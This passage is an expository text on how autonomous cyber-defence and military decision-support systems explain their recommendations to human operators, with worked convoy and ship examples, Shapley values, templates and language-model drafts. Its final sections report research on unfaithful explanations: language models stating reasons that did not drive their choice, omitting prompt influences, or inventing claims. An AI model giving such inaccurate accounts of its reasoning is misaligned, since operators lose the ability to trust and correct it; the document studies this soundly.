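For the aircraft, level 1 might be a proposal to send a radio warning. Level 2 would include the missing identification signal and the aircraft's commercial route, which is the reason for starting with a warning. At level 3, the system might predict that a civilian pilot would answer within a minute, but add that silence would not prove hostility because the pilot could be on another frequency.

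One display that Chen and colleagues describe uses icons to give a contrastive explanation to an operator choosing which uncrewed vehicle to send to a target. The size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance from a large, faint icon that the system passed over the nearest vehicle because its equipment is poorly suited to the task. In another project, a robot that accompanies soldiers is meant to report gaps in its information. For example, it should notify the operator if it has to cross open ground and has no information about cover from enemy fire.

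Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. Omitting level 2 gives the operator less to read, but it removes their best chance of noticing that the system has misread the evidence. When GPS0 was the source of the attack, Co-Decyber's isolating agent shut off the distance sensor. A request with only levels 1 and 3 would have shown the driver the proposal to disable the sensor and the prediction that navigation would recover. The driver would have needed level 2 to see that the evidence concerned a different part of the vehicle.

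One review of the research found no single best way to display uncertainty. It recommends considering ranges instead of single probabilities and using graphics to compare degrees of uncertainty. In one study of air traffic control, showing the limits of the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than giving the system's probability estimate. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Extreme probabilities are especially hard to interpret. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1.

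Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to lower the operator's trust in an unreliable system, which is the right result. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises simulation experiments in which operators performed better as the agents became more transparent. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes a later version of the model, in which transparency runs in both directions. In the convoy, this could mean letting the driver tell the system that the commander has ordered a detour.

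### A trial with cyber defenders

BMT and Mind Foundry, two companies in Britain's cyber-defence programme, spent five months testing explanations for the actions of several cooperating defence agents. They built a demonstrator for people who respond to cyber incidents or manage the response. It had one view for following a scenario step by step and another for reviewing it afterwards.

Part of the explanation came from SHAP scores. A SHAP score estimates how much one input pushed a model's output above or below its average. If the output is the value of blocking a module, a positive score means the input favoured blocking and a negative score means the input counted against blocking. Frazer-Nash reports that participants could use the contextual information to work out why the agents had acted, but found negative scores difficult to interpret. They also wanted a higher-level explanation.

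A negative score can be ambiguous. Suppose "engine running" has a score of −0.3 for blocking a module. A reader could take this to mean that the engine is faulty, that a running engine makes an attack less likely, or that blocking is more dangerous while the vehicle is moving. The score fits either of the last two readings, which call for different responses from the driver. Liebhaber and Feher's two columns avoid part of this problem because they refer only to the threat, whereas SHAP scores for an action's value combine the threat with the drawbacks of acting.

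Participants responded more favourably when the high-scoring inputs matched their own idea of what should influence the action. Explanations mattered more to them when an agent did something they disagreed with. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore favour explanations that confirm what operators already think. The harder task is to help an operator who would have chosen a different action. That operator already has this alternative, or foil, in mind, and a list of scores does not explain why the system did not propose it.

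The team concluded that explanations must suit the person's role, relate to the mission and arrive in time. They divided the subject into what happened, what the agents did, and when, where, why and how they did it, because the reasons made little sense without the rest. Revell adds that an evaluation has to separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the agent. People may give a clear explanation of a bad action a poor rating because they dislike the action, even though they can use the explanation to reject it.

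Frazer-Nash gives no participant numbers or test scores for this trial, so the trial is better evidence of which difficulties arise than of how common they are. In the programme's other work with users, Tulpa held more than ten interviews with military stakeholders to identify early requirements, and its console was designed to let users set an agent's policy, watch it work, correct it and review what it had done. Frazer-Nash confirmed in May 2025 that military users had evaluated the prototypes, but its account includes neither the requirements nor the findings.

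Frazer-Nash's newsletter *ARCD Track 1* (2023) describes the programme's explanation research as giving users "a surface level reason" for an action. Cambridge Consultants' later work includes an example of such a reason. The proposed action is to update the traffic rules for one computer because of a suspected denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. The evidence given is very high traffic on one link. That is a clear reason to suspect an attack, but an operator would still have to find out whether something harmless could explain the traffic and which legitimate users the new rules would cut off.

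### The contents of a request

These studies and the arithmetic of the decision suggest that an approval request should include eight items: the proposed action, the main evidence, the strongest contrary evidence, the uncertainty, the effect on the mission, whether the action is reversible, the consequences of waiting and the deadline. No experiment described here tested the complete list. The first four items follow from the research on explanations and displays, and match what military experts asked for in a survey reported in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023). The experts said they would trust an automated teammate more if it gave meaningful explanations and indicated its confidence, and less if it surprised them or if faulty data caused it to make mistakes.

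The effect on the mission includes both the harm the action could prevent and the harm it could do. Without knowing this effect, the operator cannot judge whether a probability of 0.81 is high enough to approve the action. The explanation should also cover the effect on the automated vehicle, since an error in the leader's navigation can take that vehicle off course too.

A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. If the convoy's crew could restore a wrongly blocked media module after a few minutes, the harm might fall from 2 to 0.2, and the threshold for blocking would drop from 0.17 to 0.2/10.2, or about 0.02. This assumes that somebody notices the mistake, since a driver who never learns that the block was unnecessary will not undo it. The ship's officer can follow a radio warning with a stronger action or none at all, but cannot reverse a missile strike on an airliner.

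Waiting also increases the expected loss, and the increase may be sudden. Suppose the false route leaves the correct one at a junction four minutes ahead. Blocking the messages before the junction averts the full loss of 10, while blocking them afterwards averts only 3. A two-minute delay adds almost nothing to the expected loss, but a six-minute delay adds 80/99 × 7, or 5.7. The request should therefore give the junction as the deadline and state what the system will do if the driver has not answered by then.

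The deadline depends on the aircraft's speed and distance. If the officer has to decide before the aircraft comes within 10 nautical miles, the aircraft has 20 nautical miles left to cover. At 250 knots this takes 4.8 minutes, long enough to call on the radio and wait for an answer. At 500 knots it takes 2.4 minutes. The request has to show how much time is left so that the officer can use it.

Delay is worthwhile only if something learned in the meantime could change the decision. If a faulty software update could explain both of the convoy's warning signs, the probability of an attack would be 0.51, still far above the threshold of 0.17 for blocking, so checking the update log first would not change that decision. The same check could change a decision to stop the convoy. In the second system, whose designers expected an ambush, the threshold for stopping was 0.63, so a probability of 0.81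 would justify stopping but 0.51 would not.

The same test helps keep a request short. A fact belongs in the request if it could change an operator's answer; otherwise it can go in the log.

### The analyst and the driver

In an invented example, a security analyst at a base and the driver of the lead vehicle could receive requests about the same action that differ greatly in wording and detail.

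| Item | For the security analyst | For the convoy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Close the media module's network port, then reset the navigation module | Disconnect the media unit and restart navigation |
| Main evidence | The media module is publishing positions, which is not its function; GPS0 and GPS1 differ by 400 metres | The media unit is sending positions that it should not send, and the map may be wrong |
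| Strongest contrary evidence | A software update at 06:10 could have caused both signs | This morning's software update could have caused the same fault |
| Uncertainty | Attack probability 0.81, or 0.51 if the update caused both signs | An attack is likely but not certain |
| Effect on the mission | Loss of the module's other functions; no position estimate for 20 seconds | No media screen, and a blank map for 20 seconds; steering and brakes keep working |
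| Reversibility | The port can reopen remotely; the reset erases the old position estimate | The media unit can come back on at the next stop |
| Cost of waiting | Position error is growing by 60 metres a minute | The convoy may take the wrong turning |
| Deadline | 14:06, when the convoy reaches the junction | The next junction, four minutes ahead |

The analyst can test the technical evidence. Someone who knows how far apart two healthy receivers usually are can interpret a gap of 400 metres, and may be able to check the update log quickly. The analyst also needs access to the full list of cues and the actions that the system rejected, because a specialist may know of a better action. However, the analyst cannot see the road from the base, and may not know that the convoy is in the middle of a busy junction, where a blank map could be dangerous.

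The driver can judge little of this evidence but can compare the map with the road signs. The driver's version of the explanation should therefore translate the technical indicators into things the driver can see from the cab. It should also describe the effects in terms of the vehicle's functions, because a driver who does not know how the modules are connected might take "loss of position estimate" to mean a loss of control.

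A driver on a difficult stretch of road may have only a few seconds, so the request could follow Chen and colleagues and begin with the action, its effect on the vehicle and the deadline. It should still include one piece of evidence that the driver can check, such as the possible mismatch between the map and the road. It can omit the attack probability, since blocking is justified at both 0.81 and 0.51. If the system proposed to stop the convoy instead, the request would have to mention the possible fault from the morning's update, because knowing about it could change the driver's answer from yes to no.

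## How an assessment is turned into a written reason

Software can produce a written reason in five steps. It records the situation and the options the system considered, picks out the few factors that mattered, chooses an alternative to compare with the proposal, writes the sentences, and checks them against the record. Picking out the factors is easier with a probability calculation, which already has a weight for each cue, than with a learned policy.

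### Recording the decision

The software has to save the record at the moment the system chooses. Ten seconds later, new messages have arrived and the position error has grown, so an explanation that used the latest data might describe a decision the system never made. For the convoy, with the same invented figures as before, the record could look like this:

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 |
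| Proposed action | Close the media module's port and reset navigation |
| Options and expected net gains | Block and reset 7.7; keep driving 0; stop −1.5 |
| Cues and their contributions | Position message from the media module +4.32; GPS0 and GPS1 differ by 400 metres +2.00 |
| Starting odds | −4.25 |
| Attack probability | 0.81 |
| Rival explanation | Software update at 06:10; probability 0.51 if it caused both cues |
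| Side effects | No media screen until the next stop; no map for 20 seconds |
| Deadline | 14:06, at the junction |

Many programs output only the winning action, so the rejected options are easily lost. Without them, the software cannot explain why the convoy should not simply stop. Some systems cannot fill every row. Co-Decyber, for example, does not calculate an attack probability. A separate detector could supply one, but the written reason should not include it if the system did not use it to choose the action.

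### Finding the cues that mattered

Deleting each cue in turn to see whether the proposal changes can fail to identify the important cues. In the convoy, the probability of an attack is 0.51 without the GPS disagreement and 0.174 without the media module's message. Both exceed the blocking threshold of 0.167, so the system would propose the same action either way, and the test would suggest that neither cue mattered. The system drops the proposal only when both cues are missing, which lowers the probability to 0.05.

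Shapley values avoid this problem by testing each cue in combination with the others. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of cooperation among several players. Here the players are cues and the gain is the change in the system's output. Let n be the number of cues, and let v(S) be the output when the system knows only the cues in the set S. The Shapley value of cue i is:

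φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of cues that does not contain cue i, and |S| is the number of cues in the set. The second bracket is the change in the output when cue i is added to the set. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order in which the cues could be added counts equally.

Two cues can arrive in only two orders, so each order has a weight of ½. The convoy's attack probability takes these values:

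| Cues the system knows | Attack probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Media module's message only | 0.51 |
| GPS disagreement only | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.81 |

message: ½ × (0.51 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.81 − 0.17) = 0.55

disagreement: ½ × (0.17 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.81 − 0.51) = 0.21

The two values add up to 0.76, the rise from 0.05 to 0.81. The software can report that the message accounts for most of the suspicion. The calculation would be the same for a learned policy, except that v would be the value of the proposed action instead of a probability.

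Each extra input doubles the number of sets the method must evaluate, so a policy with 52 inputs has more than four quadrillion sets. SHAP, the widely used software for this purpose, therefore estimates the values from a sample.

The explanation method also needs a way to represent an unknown input, because a neural network requires a number for every input. The usual solution is to substitute values from past data, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a parked vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The explanation of a real situation is then based partly on how the policy responds to impossible ones.

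Overlapping cues cause a different problem. Suppose the GPS disagreement adds no evidence once the system knows about the media module's message, so the probability with both cues is only 0.51. The message then has a Shapley value of 0.40, and the disagreement still has 0.06. These values divide the credit fairly, but a request that presented the disagreement as further evidence would mislead the driver.

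Frazer-Nash adds that SHAP and similar methods work from data close to the current case. They do not show how inputs act together or why a policy's behaviour suddenly changes. Frazer-Nash and its partner Howard Science tried to evolve an explanatory layer that would imitate a complex model over a wider range of inputs. This worked for simple cases but not for problems with several equally valid outputs, so the approach is unsuitable for many policies trained by reinforcement learning without further development.

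### An application to network defence

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies both deletion and Shapley values to agents that defend a simulated factory network. The network has 13 computers. For each computer, the agent receives four bits that show whether an attacker has scanned or exploited it and what level of access the attacker has gained. Some agents are also told whether their last action succeeded.

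The researchers removed one type of information at a time and measured how much the agent's score fell. With all its information, an agent defending against an attacker that searches the whole network scored −17.71 on average. It scored −44.70 without information about scans and −781.23 without information about the attacker's access. The Shapley values also ranked access first and scans second. For one of the other agents, however, removing the scan information lowered the score most, even though the Shapley values still ranked access first. The factor listed as most important in a request can therefore depend on which method the designer chose.

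Foley and colleagues wanted to know whether their agents were defending the network or had found an unintended way to earn rewards. Their results help answer that question, but they describe how types of information influenced the agents across many situations. An operator who must approve restoring one server needs to know what the agent had observed about that server. The Shapley values for a single decision could supply this, but other software would still have to turn them into sentences.

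### Choosing the alternative

To explain the action and not only the suspicion, the software needs an alternative to compare with the proposal. What the operator would otherwise do is a better starting point than the option with the second-highest value, which is easy to find but may be almost the same as the proposal. If the ship's system proposes a radio warning on one frequency, the second-highest option could be the same warning on another, and the officer would learn nothing useful from the comparison. The software can add another option if it differs enough to interest the operator, such as stopping the convoy.

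Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), compare actions by dividing the reward into named types. The program learns a separate value for each type, and the total value of an action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and each numbered Q belongs to one goal. To compare two actions, the software subtracts their values goal by goal. In the convoy, the expected gains divide like this:

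| Goal | Block and reset | Keep driving | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the route | +8.1 | 0 | +8.1 |
| Keep the modules working | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid standing in the open | 0 | 0 | −9.6 |
| Total | 7.7 | 0 | −1.5 |

Blocking has an advantage over driving on because it keeps the convoy on its route, and over stopping because it doesn't leave the vehicles standing in the open.

A system with many goals would produce a long list of differences. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to what they call a minimum sufficient explanation. Its core is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose the ship's system prefers a radio warning to a missile. On an invented scale, the warning is better by 6 for avoiding civilian deaths, by 2 for avoiding escalation and by 1 for saving ammunition, but worse by 4 for protecting the ship. Avoiding civilian deaths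 is enough by itself, because 6 is greater than 4. If that advantage were only 3, the explanation would also need to include avoiding escalation, since 3 + 2 is greater than 4.

An operator should see the main disadvantage as well. The reason might then read: "A warning avoids killing civilians if this is an airliner, but it leaves less time to defend the ship."

Reward decomposition can explain an action only in terms of goals that the designers included before training. Because Co-Decyber's reward has no penalty for disabling a healthy module, a decomposed version would never list this as a disadvantage. The method also gives no evidence for the threat, so a request would have to include the cues as well.

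### Simulating the alternative

Goals such as "stay on the route" are still abstract, and an operator may prefer to hear what is likely to happen. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a way to explain this. The method needs the policy, a model of the environment, the alternative the operator has in mind, and a translation from raw data into concepts a person would use.

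The software runs the model forward from the current situation with both the proposed action and the alternative. It translates the outcomes into those concepts and reports where they differ. In an invented example for the convoy, it could simulate each choice 100 times, with an attack under way in about 81 of the runs. The convoy takes the correct turning 97 times after blocking and resetting, but only 19 times if it keeps driving. The driver could then read, "If you drive on, the convoy will probably take the wrong turning."

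The simulation has to reflect the software's uncertainty about whether there is an attack. If every run included an attack, driving on would always lead to the wrong road, and the comparison would exaggerate the case for blocking.

The simulation also has to maintain the alternative for long enough. Action values usually assume that the program takes one different action and then returns to its own policy. In the convoy, the program would wait one step and then block the module, so the two simulations would end in almost the same way. A driver who refuses the request may keep refusing it, so the simulation should keep the module connected at least until the junction.

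Full accounts are sometimes as easy to use as contrasts, or easier, although Miller's review prefers contrasts. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which complete explanations were never worse than contrastive ones and participants often preferred them, at least when they were of reasonable length. The convoy's system has only three options with a few consequences each, so an analyst could see all of them. A contrast is more useful for the driver, who has less time.

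### Two policies that disagree

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, obtain an alternative by training a second policy to generate objections. Their design, C-MADF (Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework), learns a graph of causes and effects from a network's past data and converts it into a map of permitted steps. The system must therefore gather evidence between the first alert and the finished response.

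Two policies then choose among the permitted actions. The "Blue-Team" policy earns its largest rewards for stopping attacks. The "Red-Team" policy, which despite its name does not play the attacker, earns its largest rewards for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. A policy divergence score measures how much the two policies differ. One way to calculate it is to add up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each action, then halve the total.

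Suppose Blue gives a probability of 0.8 to blocking a computer's traffic and 0.2 to collecting more evidence, while Red gives 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system suspends its action and refers the decision to a person. The operator's screen shows the two policies' proposals, the evidence for and against, the divergence score, and the expected costs and benefits of each action. This is most of what a written reason needs, but the published procedure does not specify how to word it.

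Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of uncertainty, but it could also come from a difference in priorities, because the policies have different rewards. More evidence can settle uncertainty about an attack, but a difference in priorities requires the operator to decide how much disruption is acceptable, so a request should distinguish the two. A low score does not prove safety, because the policies may share a blind spot, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

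C-MADF also calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score, a weighted average of three measures called clarity, completeness and confidence. Clarity, for example, is higher when a few inputs account for most of the decision and small changes in the data do not alter the ranking of the actions. The system may act alone if the score is high, but a person decides if it is low. Despite its name, the score measures how stable and well supported the system's choice is, not whether anyone understands the explanation. The published procedure calculates the score after a step that simulates or executes the action. In a system that needs approval, that step would have to be a simulation.

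C-MADF caught 96.1% of the attacks in a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. It raised false alarms in 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detection methods. The false-alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal graph and to 21.2% without the Red-Team policy. These figures are evidence that the internal objections improve detection. No operators took part, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future tests measure how quickly people decide and how often they override the system.

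### A recommender that estimates its own ignorance

Advai's recommender uses possibility theory to represent what it has not learned. The theory grades how compatible each state of affairs is with the available information, and the grades do not have to add up to 1. If the agent has almost no relevant experience, "attack" and "no attack" can both be fully possible. A probability of 0.5 could mean either that the agent has almost no relevant experience or that it has plenty of evenly balanced evidence. A request could include a sentence such as "The system has little experience of this kind of traffic" so that the operator knows which applies.

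In a simulated network of 35 computers, the agent handled up to 118 attacks in a single run. Frazer-Nash reports that its average reward was 22 times better than that of a standard reinforcement-learning agent after limited training. The reward measures the quality of the recommended actions, but not whether the uncertainty estimates were accurate or helped anyone reject a bad recommendation.

### Writing the reason from a template

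A template is a text with gaps and a set of rules for filling them. A template for the convoy driver could be:

"The [module] is sending [message type], which it should not do, and [second cue]. [Rival explanation] could have caused the same signs. [Action] will cause [side effects], but if you [alternative], the convoy may [loss]."

The software puts the cue with the largest contribution in the first gap and takes the other entries from the record. A phrase list converts technical terms into the driver's vocabulary, so that "close the media module's port" becomes "disconnecting the media unit". The finished reason has three sentences:

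"The media unit is sending positions, which it should not do, and the two satellite receivers are giving different readings. This morning's software update could also have caused both signs. Disconnecting the unit and restarting navigation will turn off the map for 20 seconds and the media screen until the next stop, but if you keep driving without doing this, the convoy may take the wrong turning."

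Engineers can test a template thoroughly before anyone relies on it. With 8 modules, 5 actions and 4 rival explanations, there are at most 160 combinations, so people can read them all. The software also produces the text almost instantly.

The template's fixed words can be wrong, though. If the attacker hijacks GPS1 instead of the media module, the phrase "which it should not do" is false, because GPS1 is supposed to send positions. The template also has no gap for facts its designers did not foresee, so the driver might get the same text in the middle of a busy junction as on an empty road.

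Cambridge Consultants trained a separate network to label a policy's neuron activity. For systems without explicit cues, this network could fill a template, because its output already includes an action, a suspected attack and an observation. Frazer-Nash reports that making explanation one of the goals of training did not reduce the agent's performance.

### Writing the reason with a language model

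A language model can write the reason from the same record without using fixed sentences. It needs the record, a definition of each action, and instructions on who will read the reason and how long it should be. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) describes a language model that helps a learned agent defend a simulated network. The researchers wanted to avoid preparing the data by hand, but they still had to condense it and add definitions of the actions to get good answers.

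The model can also be too slow. It took about 3.69 seconds per new answer on powerful data-centre hardware, while the learned agent took milliseconds. Four seconds is acceptable when the junction is four minutes away, but a computer inside a vehicle would probably be slower.

Given the convoy's record, a language model might produce this invented draft:

"Hackers have taken over the media unit and are sending false positions, so the map no longer matches the road. This morning's software update may have let them in. Disconnecting the unit and restarting navigation will put the convoy back on course, with only a 20-second gap in the map."

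The draft is easier to read than the template's text, but most of its claims go beyond the record:

| Claim in the draft | Entry in the record | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers have taken over the media unit | Attack probability 0.81 | Describe an attack as likely |
| The map no longer matches the road | None | Delete |
| The update may have let them in | The update is a harmless rival explanation | Restore the original meaning |
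| The action will put the convoy back on course | An expected gain, not a certainty | Use "should" |
| A 20-second gap in the map | No map for 20 seconds; no media screen until the next stop | Add the media screen |

The sentence about the update contains the most harmful error. In the record, the update is the best reason to doubt that there is an attack, but the draft describes it as the way the attackers got in, so it now supports the proposal. A check that looked only for the words "software update" would pass the sentence.

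After correction, the reason could read:

"An attack on navigation is likely, because the media unit is sending positions that it should not send and the two satellite receivers disagree. This morning's software update could also have caused both signs without an attack. Disconnecting the unit and restarting navigation should restore a correct map after 20 seconds, but you will lose the media screen until the next stop. Driving on instead could take the convoy down the wrong road."

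### Checking the text

Some of these checks are simple to automate. A program can compare every number, module and action in the text with the record, and confirm that the contrary evidence and side effects are present. It can also require the language model to cite a record entry for each claim, and it can delete any claim without one. This would remove the sentence about the map and the road.

Changes in meaning are harder to catch. A second language model could check whether each sentence follows from its entry, though it may make the same mistake as the first. If a draft fails a check, the software can send the template's version, which is less fluent but more predictable.

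Comparing the written reason with the record cannot reveal an error in the record itself. If the software has stored the wrong side effect or left out an option, both the template and the language model will repeat the mistake. The written reason can also match the record even though the recorded factors are not the ones that determined the choice.

### Agents that state their own reason

When a language model chooses the action itself, it can give a reason in the same answer. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simulated network that several agents defend. At each step, the model receives a short report of its last action, any suspicious activity and messages from the other agents. It returns an action and a sentence or so justifying it. If the software cannot read the answer, the agent does nothing for that step.

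The researchers grouped 499 reasons from one run by similarity. The largest group, with 202 reasons, concerned precautions such as setting up decoys when there was no sign of an attack. A reason like that could apply at almost any quiet moment, so it would give an operator little basis for judging the proposed action.

Some of the model's reasons were wrong. In several cases it attributed a warning to the wrong agent, for example to agent 4 when agent 3 had sent it. The agents exchange these warnings as eight bits, which an ordinary program could decode without error before they reach the language model. The model also sometimes misstated what an action does. When the instructions did not define "Remove", the model took it to mean disconnecting a computer, but in the simulation "Remove" deletes hostile processes. An operator who relied on that explanation would have approved the action expecting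 it to disconnect the computer.

A team of only language models scored −2,547 on average, while a team trained by reinforcement learning scored −493. The language models also took about 104 times as long. Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, so the gap in scores is a poor guide to current systems. The errors in the reasons are still worth testing for, because a more fluent model could make them harder to notice.

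Tulpa's language models outscored a reinforcement-learning agent and performed best in teams of five or six. One role was a "Green Advocate", a name that suggests a spokesman for the network's ordinary users. According to Frazer-Nash, likely causes of the models' unpredictable or inappropriate actions include a bias towards words that the prompt repeats or puts in certain positions, and a tendency to invent actions that do not exist.

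A fixed list of actions prevents the last of these faults. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a language model that advises a learned network defender during training. In one of its two test networks, the model can recommend only that the defender analyse, clean or restore a specific computer, and the software validates each answer before using it. This kind of check would stop an invented action from reaching an operator, but it would not detect a false reason for a permitted action.

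Another company, ADSP, used GPT-4 without special training and gave it a written description of each situation. According to Frazer-Nash, the agent won 90% of its runs in a simulation of a ship's control systems and all of its runs in a simulated computer network. ADSP added a module that explains the agent's decisions. The win rates don't measure whether these explanations are correct, because an agent can win with a good action while giving a wrong reason for it.

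## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A faithful explanation states what determined the system's choice. One of Co-Decyber's agents learned to reset navigation regardless of what it observed. Suppose a language model writes this request for it during a real attack: "Reset navigation, because the two satellite receivers disagree." The receivers do disagree, and the convoy does need a reset. However, the agent would have proposed a reset even if the receivers had agreed, so the stated reason played no part in its choice.

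### Faithful, plausible, accurate and right

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A reason can also be accurate, meaning that its claims about the world are true, and the action it supports can be right or wrong. Each of these invented requests lacks one of the four properties:

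| Reason in the request | Plausible | Accurate | Faithful | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reset navigation, because the receivers disagree", for the agent that always resets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Block the media unit, because it is sending positions and the receivers are 400 metres apart", when a software fault has turned 40 metres into 400 during a real attack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
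| "Block the media unit, because the engine has been running for an hour", from a policy whose simulated attacks all came late in the journey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Block the media unit, because it is sending positions and the receivers disagree", when this morning's update caused both signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer could see from the absurd-sounding reason about the engine that the policy had learned a coincidence. If software rewrote the reason to sound more sensible, nobody would notice the fault. A faithful reason can still support a mistake. In the last request, the attack probability is 0.81, so about one in five such requests would be a false alarm.

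Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the system reasoned would not need one. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. The text itself may reveal little about how an answer was produced. In an experiment described in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), language models either solved a maths problem step by step or received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. Both kinds of text ended in the same correct answer. For five of the seven models, surface features of the text barely helped to tell the two kinds apart. Programs that read the models' internal activity distinguished them better than chance for all seven.

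### Testing a reason by changing the situation

One way to test a stated reason is to change the factor it cites and check whether the action changes too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this test to a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. The model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. A possible reason was that the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested the limits of the range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

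The repetition matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. Repeated runs account for variation in the answers, but the explanations can also vary between runs.

A complementary test keeps only the factors cited in the explanation. If they are enough to account for the choice, the system should propose the same action.

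Both tests are easy to run on the convoy. The system that proposes to block the media module and the one whose designers expect an ambush, which proposes to stop, could give the same reason: the media module is sending positions and the GPS receivers disagree. An engineer can repeat each calculation with some of the cues missing:

| Cues left in | Attack probability | System that proposed blocking | System that proposed stopping |
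|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | Block and reset | Stop |
| Media module's message only | 0.51 | Block and reset | Block and reset |
| GPS disagreement only | 0.17 | Block and reset | Block and reset |
| Neither | 0.05 | Keep driving | Keep driving |

With neither cue, both systems keep driving, so the cited evidence influenced both proposals. With only the media module's message removed, the system that proposed stopping no longer does so. The system that proposed blocking still does, although the expected net gain from blocking falls from 7.7 to 0.09. The test should therefore record changes in the expected gain as well as in the action. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is not true when the action depends on a threshold.

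The stopping system's stated reason does not fully explain its choice because it leaves out the higher value that its designers gave to stopping. If the engineer replaces that value with the other system's and keeps all the evidence the same, the system blocks the module instead. The two cues explain why the system acted, but the expected ambush explains why it chose to stop.

### Predicting the next choice

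Another test is whether a reader of the explanation can predict what the system will do in a similar situation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides this into generality, meaning that the explanation lets the reader make predictions about other cases, and precision, meaning that those predictions are correct. "Block the module because the threat is high" has little generality, because the driver cannot tell from it what counts as a high threat. "Reset navigation because the receivers disagree" suggests that there will be no reset when they agree, which is wrong for the agent that always resets.

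Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the test into a score called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an engineer correctly predicts 80 of the convoy system's next 100 choices without seeing its reasons and 86 after reading them. The reasons reduced the engineer's errors by 30%, for a score of 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. A negative score would mean that the reasons misled the engineer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both human readers and language models.

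A high score is still indirect evidence. If the convoy's attacks always started after an hour, a reader could predict the system's choices from the engine's running time even if the system never used that time to make them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests depend on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input.

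### Templates and invented motives

A template that takes its facts from an explicit model is faithful to that model by construction, because the contributions it puts into words are the same numbers the system added to reach its probability. The model may still be wrong about the world. The template also has to include whatever made the system propose one action over another, such as the expected ambush.

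The guarantee fails if other software can alter the choice after the calculation, for example through a rule that always stops the convoy near a bridge. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language model that researchers took to show which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on this. For the convoy, an engineer can verify the claim by feeding the recorded values back into the whole system and checking that it proposes the same action.

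A language model that describes another agent has no such connection to the choice. If it is given only the situation and the action, it has to infer a motive, and the most likely motive for an agent of that type may not be the real one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated search for disaster victims. Some agents removed rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments when both strategies called for the same next step and had GPT-4 explain it. GPT-4 tended to attribute the step to rescue work. For the agents that explored first, it identified the right strategy in none of 20 cases, even when it had examples of the agent's earlier behaviour.

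The researchers then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. When GPT-4 also received the questions the tree used to reach the action, it identified the strategy in 90% of cases of the same kind, but named the agent's exact goal in only 35%. The improvement mattered because readers in a separate trial could not reliably spot invented facts. However, such an explanation is faithful to the tree, which only approximates the agent.

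In the convoy, a language model shown the agent's navigation reset would naturally write that the agent had detected false positions, because that is what a reset is for. But this agent's policy contains no condition that depends on detecting false positions.

### What a model leaves out about itself

Even when a language model chooses the action itself, its explanation may not give the real reason for the choice, because the model may generate the explanation through a different process. For example, an officer's remark in the prompt could make one action more likely, and the model could then write a sound tactical argument for that action without mentioning the remark.

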